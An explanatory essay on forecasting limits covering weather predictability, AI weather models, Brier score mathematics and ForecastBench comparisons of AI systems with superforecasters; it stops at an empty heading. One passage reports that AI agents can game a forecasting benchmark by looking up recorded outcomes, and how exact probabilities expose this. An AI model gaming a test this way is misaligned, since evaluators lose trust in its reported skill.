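Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026, gives some idea of how DeepMind's model compares with human forecasters. The storm's forecast track shifted well to the east in the last 72 hours before its closest approach. DeepMind's track errors were substantially lower than those of the official forecast or any other model, but its early forecasts varied far more from one to the next than the National Hurricane Center's. The official forecast, though less accurate, may therefore have been easier for people on Kauaʻi to use when deciding whether to prepare.

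## How much further can weather forecast errors fall?

In 2016, five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts did in 1990. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give this as an example of progress from better computer models and ask how long that progress can continue.

Weather forecasts go wrong for three reasons. Instruments don't measure the air everywhere, so the forecast's starting state contains errors. The model that calculates the weather for the following days is imperfect. And the atmosphere amplifies disturbances far too small to measure until they change the weather across continents.

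Better observations can improve a forecast's starting state, and better models can improve the calculation. But nobody can measure every gust of wind, and the growth of tiny disturbances would limit how far ahead weather can be predicted even with a perfect model and nearly perfect instruments. Meteorologists usually state this limit as the lead time beyond which a forecast is no closer to the real weather than a random weather map from the same season.

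### Why smaller starting errors may stop helping

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 32 units. A forecast that starts with an error of 1 lasts ten days, because 1 has to double five times to reach 32. Halving the starting error adds one doubling, which makes the forecast last two days longer. If every further halving also added two days, there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasts could reach, and ten halvings would produce a 30-day forecast.

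*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* estimates that errors in current AI weather models double every 1.5 to 2.3 days, so two days is a realistic figure for the doubling time.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less forgiving than this, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. In his simplified model, individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. As forecasters remove the larger errors from the starting state, the errors that remain are in small features, where they grow fastest. Each halving then buys less time. If it buys half as much as the one before, the gains are 2 days, 1 day, half a day and so on, and their total never reaches 4 days:

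| Times the starting error has halved | Forecast length if every halving buys 2 days | Forecast length if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1 | 12 days | 12 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 13 days |
| 3 | 16 days | 13.5 days |
| 10 | 30 days | just under 14 days |

In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Physics Today, 2024), Palmer applies the same arithmetic to the size of a model's grid boxes. If halving the box size extends a 7-day forecast to 10.5 days, halving it again extends the forecast only to 12.25 days, and further halvings bring it closer to 14 days but never past that. Meteorologists call this finite limit the "butterfly effect", although many people use the phrase for any sensitivity to small changes.

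The familiar two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors took five days to double. Lorenz's model left out important processes, and he later accepted that it could not give a reliable figure for the real atmosphere.

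### Estimates from physics-based models

Zhang and colleagues excluded model error by comparing forecasts from ECMWF's IFS model with each other. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states differed by about as much as the real errors in ECMWF's analyses in one set of runs, and by a tenth as much in the other.

With realistic starting differences, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as different from each other as random weather maps. With the smaller starting differences, they took 14 to 15 days. The researchers conclude that forecasts of mid-latitude weather, which were then useful for 9 to 10 days, could be extended by another three to five. If errors had doubled steadily every two days, a tenfold reduction in the starting differences would have added 6.6 days.

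An equation that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the results shows where the rest of the gain went:

rate of error growth = (αε + β) × (1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, and the last factor stops the growth when ε reaches 1. The term αε makes small errors grow exponentially, so a smaller error grows more slowly. The term β is the rate at which thunderstorms and other small-scale processes add error, however small ε is. If β were zero, a forecast with no starting error would stay perfect. Because β is above zero, reducing the starting error helps little once αε is much smaller than β. According to the fitted curve, a reduction far beyond the tenfold one would extend useful forecasts by only hours or even minutes.

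The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. In these runs it was under three days for features smaller than 200 km, under five days for those smaller than 400 km and under ten days for those smaller than 1,000 km.

Žagar and Szunyogh criticised the study's method, partly over model error. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answer that model error does not affect a limit defined for a perfect model. This is fair as a definition, but the estimated limit still depends on whether the IFS amplifies small disturbances as fast as the real atmosphere does. A single pair of runs with a US model on a much finer 3 km grid gave similar growth. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to resolve more small-scale instability, which would make their estimate slightly optimistic.

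Other estimates are longer. Vonich and Hakim cite similarly designed experiments in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite an estimate of about 23 days for ensembles, which can still give useful probabilities when no single forecast is reliable.

The butterfly effect is probably not yet the main problem for today's forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale starting state, rather than errors that spread up from the smallest scales, may often limit even regional forecasts. Selz and others (2022) estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main problem once starting errors fell to about a tenth of their current size.

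### AI models without a butterfly effect

In 2023, Selz and Craig found that the AI model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they repeated the test with five more AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast. They started five forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of today's typical starting error.

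In ICON, a German physics-based model, the squared differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mainly in areas of rain. After about two days, growth slowed to one doubling per day, so the differences themselves doubled every two days, as in the example above. Pangu-Weather and another AI model, Aurora, showed only the slow growth from the beginning. GraphCast and several others showed faster growth at first, but it came from numerical noise spread over the map with no relation to rain. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

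Selz and Craig then reduced the starting differences from 100% to 0.1% of today's errors and measured how long the forecasts took to drift apart by a set amount. In ICON, this time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, it kept rising with every reduction, as if the weather were predictable indefinitely.

This doesn't show that the weather is predictable indefinitely, because two runs of a model can agree and both be wrong. A program that forecast 15 degrees and light cloud every day, whatever the starting state, would show no error growth but would be useless.

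Newer AI ensembles may have the same weakness, but the evidence is limited. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four and concluded that they have difficulty reproducing the fast initial growth of small-scale differences. In three of them, however, these differences were already about as large as they could get at the first step. Only NeuralGCM, which combines physics with AI, started with differences small enough for fast growth to show, and none appeared. All the forecasts started from the same day.

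In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that AI models both miss the butterfly effect and forecast accurately because their training data leave out most small, fast motions. They tested this idea on a simple system of equations, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design on data from this system that differed in completeness.

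Both networks modeled the same system, which has a butterfly effect. The network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. The network given all the variables reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. So a model can forecast large-scale weather better by learning the average influence of small-scale motions than by tracking each one, even when those motions limit how far ahead anyone can forecast.

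Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time had no butterfly effect and made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Small errors grew much faster in the version that advances one hour at a time, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the simple system, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and may add some error each time.

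### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to look for starting states that would have given better forecasts. They started a forecast from ERA5, a record of past weather, and compared it with ERA5's data for the following days. They calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process hundreds of times over longer and longer periods.

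They did this for 732 start times in 2020. The adjusted states lowered the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average, so the typical error was about 63% smaller. For 61 of the start times, they fitted the starting state to the following 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation of those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. But Vonich and Hakim argue that the result still matters for the limit, because if small disturbances wiped out all predictability after two weeks, no starting state should lead to a good 30-day forecast of the real atmosphere. The adjustments were about the size of the usual errors in an analysis, so the adjusted states could plausibly be closer to the truth than the original ones.

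If the adjusted states were closer to the truth, they should have helped other models about as much as they helped GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, its squared error fell by at most 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same lead time. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which may explain some of the gap, but much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

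A newer experiment by the same researchers weakens the case for a longer limit. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 forecasts and left the starting state unchanged. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers in the model reduced the ten-day error by 86%, as much as adjusting the starting state had. Adjusting only 1,536 numbers, or 0.004% of the model, still reduced it by 71%.

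If changing either the model or the starting state removes the same error, the improvement doesn't show which was wrong. The result with 1,536 numbers also suggests that a forecast which amplifies small changes is easy to steer towards an outcome the experimenter already knows. Vonich and Hakim now write that they are unsure whether the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer predictability limit, because they can't tell how much of the improvement is genuine correction and how much is overfitting.

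They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this restriction, the reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. The results with the restriction are a better guide to how much error came from the starting state, but they may still be too high because the two models were trained on the same data and could share some errors.

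Finding better starting states without hindsight is much harder. *HealDA* (2026) describes an AI system that produces starting states for AI forecasts, but these were less accurate than ERA5's. Adding a previous forecast as an input improved them by only about 10%. One obstacle is that there are few examples, since 20 years of weather contain only 7,300 days.

### The room left below today's errors

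If errors double every two days, Zhang and colleagues' gain of three to five days would make the error in a five-day forecast roughly 65–80% lower than in 2016. A single forecast for a particular day more than two weeks ahead would hardly improve. Even the three-to-five-day gain would require starting errors a tenth of their 2016 size, which Zhang and colleagues think is probably unachievable.

AI models have so far achieved only a small part of this possible improvement. If errors double at the same rate, the AIFS's 5–15% advantage over the IFS is equivalent to about 4 to 11 hours of extra forecast range.

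The estimate of three to five days measures how fast two runs of a physics-based model drift apart, so it does not strictly apply to AI models. The real limit is further away if the physics-based model amplifies small disturbances faster than the atmosphere does, and nearer if it amplifies them more slowly. In the first case, an AI model could pass the estimated limit. The atmosphere's own limit applies to every forecaster, including an AI model whose runs never drift apart.

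Forecasts made in advance could show that the estimate is too short if they stayed useful well beyond 15 days, over many start dates, when scored against the real weather. The 30-day forecasts don't meet that test because Vonich and Hakim fitted them to the outcome. Pangu-Weather's forecasts, made without hindsight, reached 9.3 days, close to the 9 to 10 days that Zhang and colleagues reported for physics-based forecasts.

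## What is the lowest Brier score a forecaster could reach?

Weather researchers can estimate a predictability limit by comparing two runs of a model, but no one can rerun an election to make the same comparison. For world events, we can show mathematically from the Brier score that a limit exists, but we can't determine its value that way.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that grading systems gave forecasters a reason to predict something other than what they expected to happen, and he wanted a score that didn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and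 lower is better.

Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. Karger and colleagues, like most researchers who test AI forecasters, count the error for only one outcome, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. These are the scores for five possible forecasts:

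| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1625 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average gives the first score a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.8. It is lowest for a forecast of 20%, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% does best on average by saying so. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. Simpler scores often lack it. If the score were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, an honest forecast of 20% would average 0.32 and a forecast of 0% only 0.2, so forecasters would do best by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%.

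Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, derives the general rule. If the chance of the event is p and the forecast is f, then

expected score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's error, and it disappears when f equals p. The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain f, so no forecast can reduce it. Aldous calls it "irreducible randomness". At p = 0.2 it is 0.16, which is the lowest expected score for that question. A forecast of 0.3 adds 0.01, and a forecast of 0.25 adds 0.0025.

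The lowest expected Brier score for a set of questions is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of each event. It is 0 if every outcome is certain and 0.25 if every question is a coin toss. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that perfect predictions can score close to 0.25, which is the score of someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. A lucky forecaster can score below the expected minimum on a particular set of questions.

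### Which parts of the score a forecaster can change

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split a forecaster's record into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the questions by the forecast given. The calibration term is the average squared difference between each forecast and how often the events with that forecast happened. Resolution is the average squared difference between those frequencies and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. Here is an invented record of 100 questions:

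| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

Half the events happened, so the uncertainty term is 0.25. Adding the calibration term of 0.008 and subtracting the resolution term of 0.072 gives a Brier score of 0.186.

This forecaster is overconfident. If she had said 20% instead of 10% and 80% instead of 90%, the calibration term would be zero and her score would be 0.178. She could make that correction without knowing anything about the individual events. To raise her resolution, she would have to get better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. She can't change the uncertainty, which depends only on the questions.

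A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of the front-runners won when she gave each a one in ten chance. But her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, because her better resolution outweighs her worse calibration.

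AI forecasters can improve both their calibration and their ability to rank events by likelihood. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model on past news events, using the Brier score as the reward. They tested it on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". Answering 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. The model scored 0.186 before training and 0.165 afterwards. The average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 11 percentage points to 6. Its ability to rank events improved less. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the chance that it assigned a higher probability to the one that happened rose from 72% to 75%.

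Murphy's uncertainty term is the score of someone who knows only the overall frequency. A forecaster with any resolution can beat it, so it is not the lowest possible score. We can't tell from the record how much more resolution was possible. Of the 40 questions to which the invented forecaster gave 10%, half may have had a 5% chance and half a 35% chance. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would average 0.1375 on them, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20% on all 40. The table would look the same whether the questions differed in this way or all had a 20% chance.

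### A floor that depends on what the forecaster knows

The chance p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that, judging by the newspapers, a parliament has a 20% chance of passing a bill this week. A forecaster who phones some of the members might learn enough to say 5% or 35%, each equally often. This would lower her floor from 0.16 to an average of 0.1375. A party leader who has already counted the votes might have a floor close to zero.

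*The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that more information always improves the best possible expected score, unless it leaves the best forecast unchanged. An AI system that reads a thousand articles can therefore achieve a lower Brier score than the lowest one possible for people who read ten.

Researchers can calculate the lowest possible Brier score exactly if they write the programs that generate the cases. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this in three areas, including companies that may default on their debts. An AI model reads a memo containing only some of the facts that decide the outcome. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to new loans. Given the memo, the company's exact chance of default is 12.3%, so the lowest Brier score a forecaster can expect is 0.108. Hiding more facts makes even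 the best possible predictions less accurate.

Knowing the exact chances also helps detect cheating. Dai and colleagues note that AI agents can get perfect accuracy by looking up the recorded outcomes. The same answers were less accurate than the best possible predictions from the memos when scored against the exact chances.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, writes that the true probability of a real event "is not and never can be known". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) makes the same point, noting that we see only what happened in the "single timeline" we have access to. The best forecaster's long-run score is an upper bound on the lowest reachable score, since nobody with the same information can stay below that minimum for long. But if the best forecaster's score is 0.10, the minimum could be 0.09 or 0.02, so we can't tell how close the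 best forecasters are to it.

We can't work out the lowest reachable score from a forecaster's own probabilities either. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes calculating the score she would expect if all her probabilities were right, the average of f(1 − f). The overconfident forecaster in the table would expect 0.122 but scored 0.186, so her probabilities were too extreme. After the correction to 20% and 80%, both figures are 0.178. But the two figures can match even when a forecaster isn't near the lowest score she could reach, since someone who says 50% on every question would expect 0.25 and score 0.25.

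Event forecasting has a measurement limit too, because some questions are resolved incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one method of resolving questions automatically, and repeated disputes over outcomes on the prediction market Polymarket. Suppose 3% of recorded outcomes are wrong at random. For an event with a 20% chance, the expected Brier score of a perfect forecast then rises from 0.16 to 0.171. This increase is slightly larger than the 0.01 that a forecasting error of ten percentage points would add if all outcomes were recorded correctly.

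### How many questions it takes to separate strong forecasters

A forecaster who is off by an amount e on every question has an expected score that is e² worse than a perfect forecaster's. For an error of 5 percentage points the gap is 0.0025, and for 1 point it is 0.0001. Luck also matters less as the two forecasters get closer together, but it shrinks more slowly than the gap. If one says p and the other says p + e, their scores on a question differ by

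e × (2p + e − 2X)

where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Only X is random, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the difference has a standard deviation of 2e√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.2 this is 0.8e. Over N independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.8e ÷ √N. Halving e therefore halves the luck but divides the gap by four.

Researchers usually look for a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which two equally good forecasters would show by chance in only 5% of tests. Setting e² equal to 1.96 × 0.8e ÷ √N gives the number of questions:

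| Error on every question | Expected gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | about 250 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 980 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | about 24,600 |

Even a test of this size has only a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because the observed gap will be smaller than expected about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions.

In practice, testers compare two imperfect forecasters and don't know p. MacKay shows that if the forecasters' probabilities typically differ by d, the standard error of the difference between their scores over N questions is at most d ÷ √N. With a typical difference of 10 percentage points and 100 questions, that limit is 0.01, so one forecaster must lead by about 0.02, or two standard errors, before the lead is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for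 the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes he was probably lucky.

The same rule applies to Turtel and colleagues' models. They trained one model on the Brier score and another on a different score, and the two got Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653. If the models' probabilities typically differ by 5 percentage points, the standard error of the gap between their scores could be as high as 0.0016, about three times the gap of 0.0005.

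Luck matters even more when two forecasters answer different questions, because it no longer affects both scores in the same way. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 model on 334 questions, with a standard error of 0.010. Reducing that standard error to 0.001 would take more than 31,000 similar questions.

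The winner of a large tournament may also not be one of its most accurate forecasters. Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' forecasts varied much more, and a few scored better because their errors happened to be in the direction of what actually occurred.

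When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, so that even the best were typically off by 5 points or more, better forecasters were more likely to win. The paradox appears when the leaders are close to the lowest score they could reach. His model assumes that contestants err independently, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes. A long record is better evidence of skill than a single win, and Aldous cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, two years in a row.

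### Why linked questions count for less

Independent questions are hard to find. Karger and colleagues ask some of ForecastBench's questions for eight different dates, from a week to ten years ahead. If the number of protests in a country rises sharply, several of those answers may change together. If questions come in groups of eight and the score differences within a group have an average correlation of 0.5, each group provides as much information as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent questions. The number of questions needed would then rise from the 980 in the table to about 4,400.

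Paleka and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which one event affects most of the questions. Suppose the questions are about which policies will be adopted after an election that each of two parties is equally likely to win. Each policy has a 90% chance if party A wins and a 10% chance if party B wins. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes A will win and answers 90% on every question. He scores about 0.09 if A wins and about 0.73 if B wins. His expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but he beats the honest forecaster half the time.

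Adding ten thousand more questions about the same election wouldn't change this. If testers compare many AI models, some may have guessed right by luck, so the top score probably overstates the leading model's skill.

AI can now write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). This solves the shortage of questions, but they may not be independent, because a single pandemic or war can affect thousands of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that one election doesn't decide all the results.

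### Rare events and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is a poor measure of skill on rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.01%, she has underestimated the risk by a factor of 100. Her expected Brier score is only about 0.0001 above the lowest possible, the same gap as for someone who gives a fair coin a 51% chance of heads.

The logarithmic score is the usual alternative. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If she gave it 50%, she scores 0.69, and if she gave it 0.01%, she scores 9.2. Lower is again better, and honest forecasts again do best on average. The two scores treat these errors very differently:

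| True chance | Forecast | Brier score above the floor | Logarithmic score above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

The logarithmic score penalizes the second error about 180 times as much as the first, so it suits insurers and others who must prepare for disasters.

A benchmark that averages Brier scores can also give a better rank to the forecaster who is less useful to such a user. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. Another who knows only that the rare events each have a 5% chance, but improves their average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and ranks higher.

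*The problem with the Brier score* argues that meteorologists should stop using it for such reasons and switch to scores like the logarithmic one. But under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no number of good forecasts can make up for. The same can happen to a forecaster who was right if the question is resolved wrongly.

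Researchers often cap the logarithmic score's penalty so that it can't be infinite. Turtel and colleagues limit all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is 6.9. But *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a capped score doesn't always reward honesty. If the penalty stops growing below 0.1%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance does better on average by saying 0%, because she loses nothing extra if the event happens and gains slightly if it doesn't.

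The logarithmic score doesn't make strong forecasters much easier to separate either. For an event with a 20% chance and an error of 5 points, separating them takes about 1,040 questions with the logarithmic score, compared with 980 with the Brier score. Rare events also provide little evidence under both scores, because an event with a 1% chance happens on average only once in a hundred questions.

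## Have AI systems passed the best human forecasters on world events?

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best people at forecasting world events, but nobody had shown that they were better. Two long-running comparisons support this. ForecastBench scores AI systems against superforecasters who answered a set of its questions in 2024. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI programs and its own professional forecasters answer the same questions. People were ahead in both in 2025, but in 2026 the gap became too small to distinguish from luck.

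### What ForecastBench asks

Old questions are the quickest test of a forecasting system because testers can score the answers immediately, but a system that searches the web may find articles written after the event. In the 2025 report *AIA Forecaster*, a system tested on old questions was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives Brier scores of 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecasters. It also reports that leaked information affected 1.65% of the system's search results, and concludes that no claim of this kind had yet ruled out both leakage and luck.

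ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, releases new questions every two weeks. Karger and colleagues gave AI teams 24 hours to answer, too little time for people to do so by hand.

Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from a template and a data series, such as share prices, interest rates or protest counts. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and similar platforms and are usually about single events, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

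The main competition is the tournament leaderboard, where developers may use any tools. On market questions, they also see the probability that the platform gave about ten days before the deadline. The superforecasters saw such probabilities too, but they forecast only once, in July 2024, and many of their questions are still open. In *The Copier Line*, a statistical analysis of the benchmark, Dominus (2026) counts 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions from that round that had resolved by August 2026. Because the two types of question count equally toward the overall score, each of those market questions has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

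### How to compare forecasters who answered different questions

Today's AI systems have never answered the superforecasters' questions from 2024, so a plain comparison of Brier scores would depend on whose questions were easier. ForecastBench corrects for this with a difficulty-adjusted score. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Brier score | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
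| Superforecasters | 0.15 | |
| Older AI model | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| New AI system | | 0.09 |

We would expect the superforecasters to lead the new system by 0.02 if both had answered the same questions. They answered different sets, but an older model answered both. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.05 on their set, and the new system beat it by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The new system's raw score is much better than the superforecasters', but the 2026 questions were probably easier, because the older model scored about 0.08 better on them.

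For dataset questions, ForecastBench does this for all forecasters and questions at once. It treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy and the question's difficulty, and finds the values that fit the data best. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for the adjustment:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

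If we use the older model's scores as the difficulty, the average difficulty is 0.16. The superforecasters get 0.15 − 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.11, and the new system gets 0.09 − 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.13.

This works only if the older model was equally good in both years. A model that can't read the news gets worse at forecasting as its knowledge ages, which makes new questions look harder than they are and the systems that answer them look better than they are. The institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its training data are more than a year old. The comparison then relies on a chain of models, each sharing questions with the next, and errors can build up along the chain. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that even the first 2025 models had no questions in common with the superforecasters.

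For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 70% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% would score 0.04, beating the market by 0.05. This method doesn't need a chain of models, but it assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024.

The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, rankings by adjusted score correlated with true skill at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the plain Brier score.

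Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the results as a *Brier Index*, which runs from 0% to 100%:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts the superforecasters' adjusted score of 0.086 to 70.6% on an index where perfect forecasts get 100% and always saying 50% gets 50%. A forecaster would also get 70.6% by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. The index doesn't mean the superforecasters were right 70.6% of the time.

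Because of the square root, the index on a single question falls in proportion to the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, so it is not strictly proper. When a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute agreed but said the ranking was unaffected.

### From a human lead to a statistical tie

In the 2024 round, the superforecasters beat every AI model by a margin too large to be luck, and the best models did about as well as the median forecast from ordinary members of the public. By October 2025, several models had passed the public. Bastani and colleagues gave the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). GPT-4, almost two years older, scored 0.131.

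The next update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the superforecasters' lead was 0.017. Two outside entries shared second place. xAI gave its model Grok 4.20 web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a system that splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If the result is far from the market price, another model reviews it. This review alone improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

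In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027. In July 2026, about ten months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

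A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there are too few questions to tell them apart. The second possibility matters a great deal here because only 57 market questions had resolved. Dominus puts the superforecasters' Brier score on those questions 0.017 below that of the market price on the due date, with a margin of error of about ±0.017. That margin is as large as the superforecasters' overall lead a few months earlier.

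Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In August its index was 76.6%, compared with 75.6% for the superforecasters. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters had led the best AI system by 80.3% to 75.8%. Their index fell even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because it depends on the average difficulty of all resolved questions, which had risen by 37%.

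Undoing the formula shows that the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's in both months. The best AI system's score was about 0.002 worse than the market's in April and 0.022 better in August. AI systems improved a lot in those four months, but Cassi's lead of 0.005 over the superforecasters is well within the margin of error.

The evidence that AI systems have passed the best human forecasters is stronger on dataset questions. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only these questions and lists new systems after about ten days instead of 50.

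The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the comparison with 2024, but it had published no results by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, but he was still citing the July result. There is good evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans, but ForecastBench does not provide good evidence that they beat them. The institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

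### Is the comparison fair?

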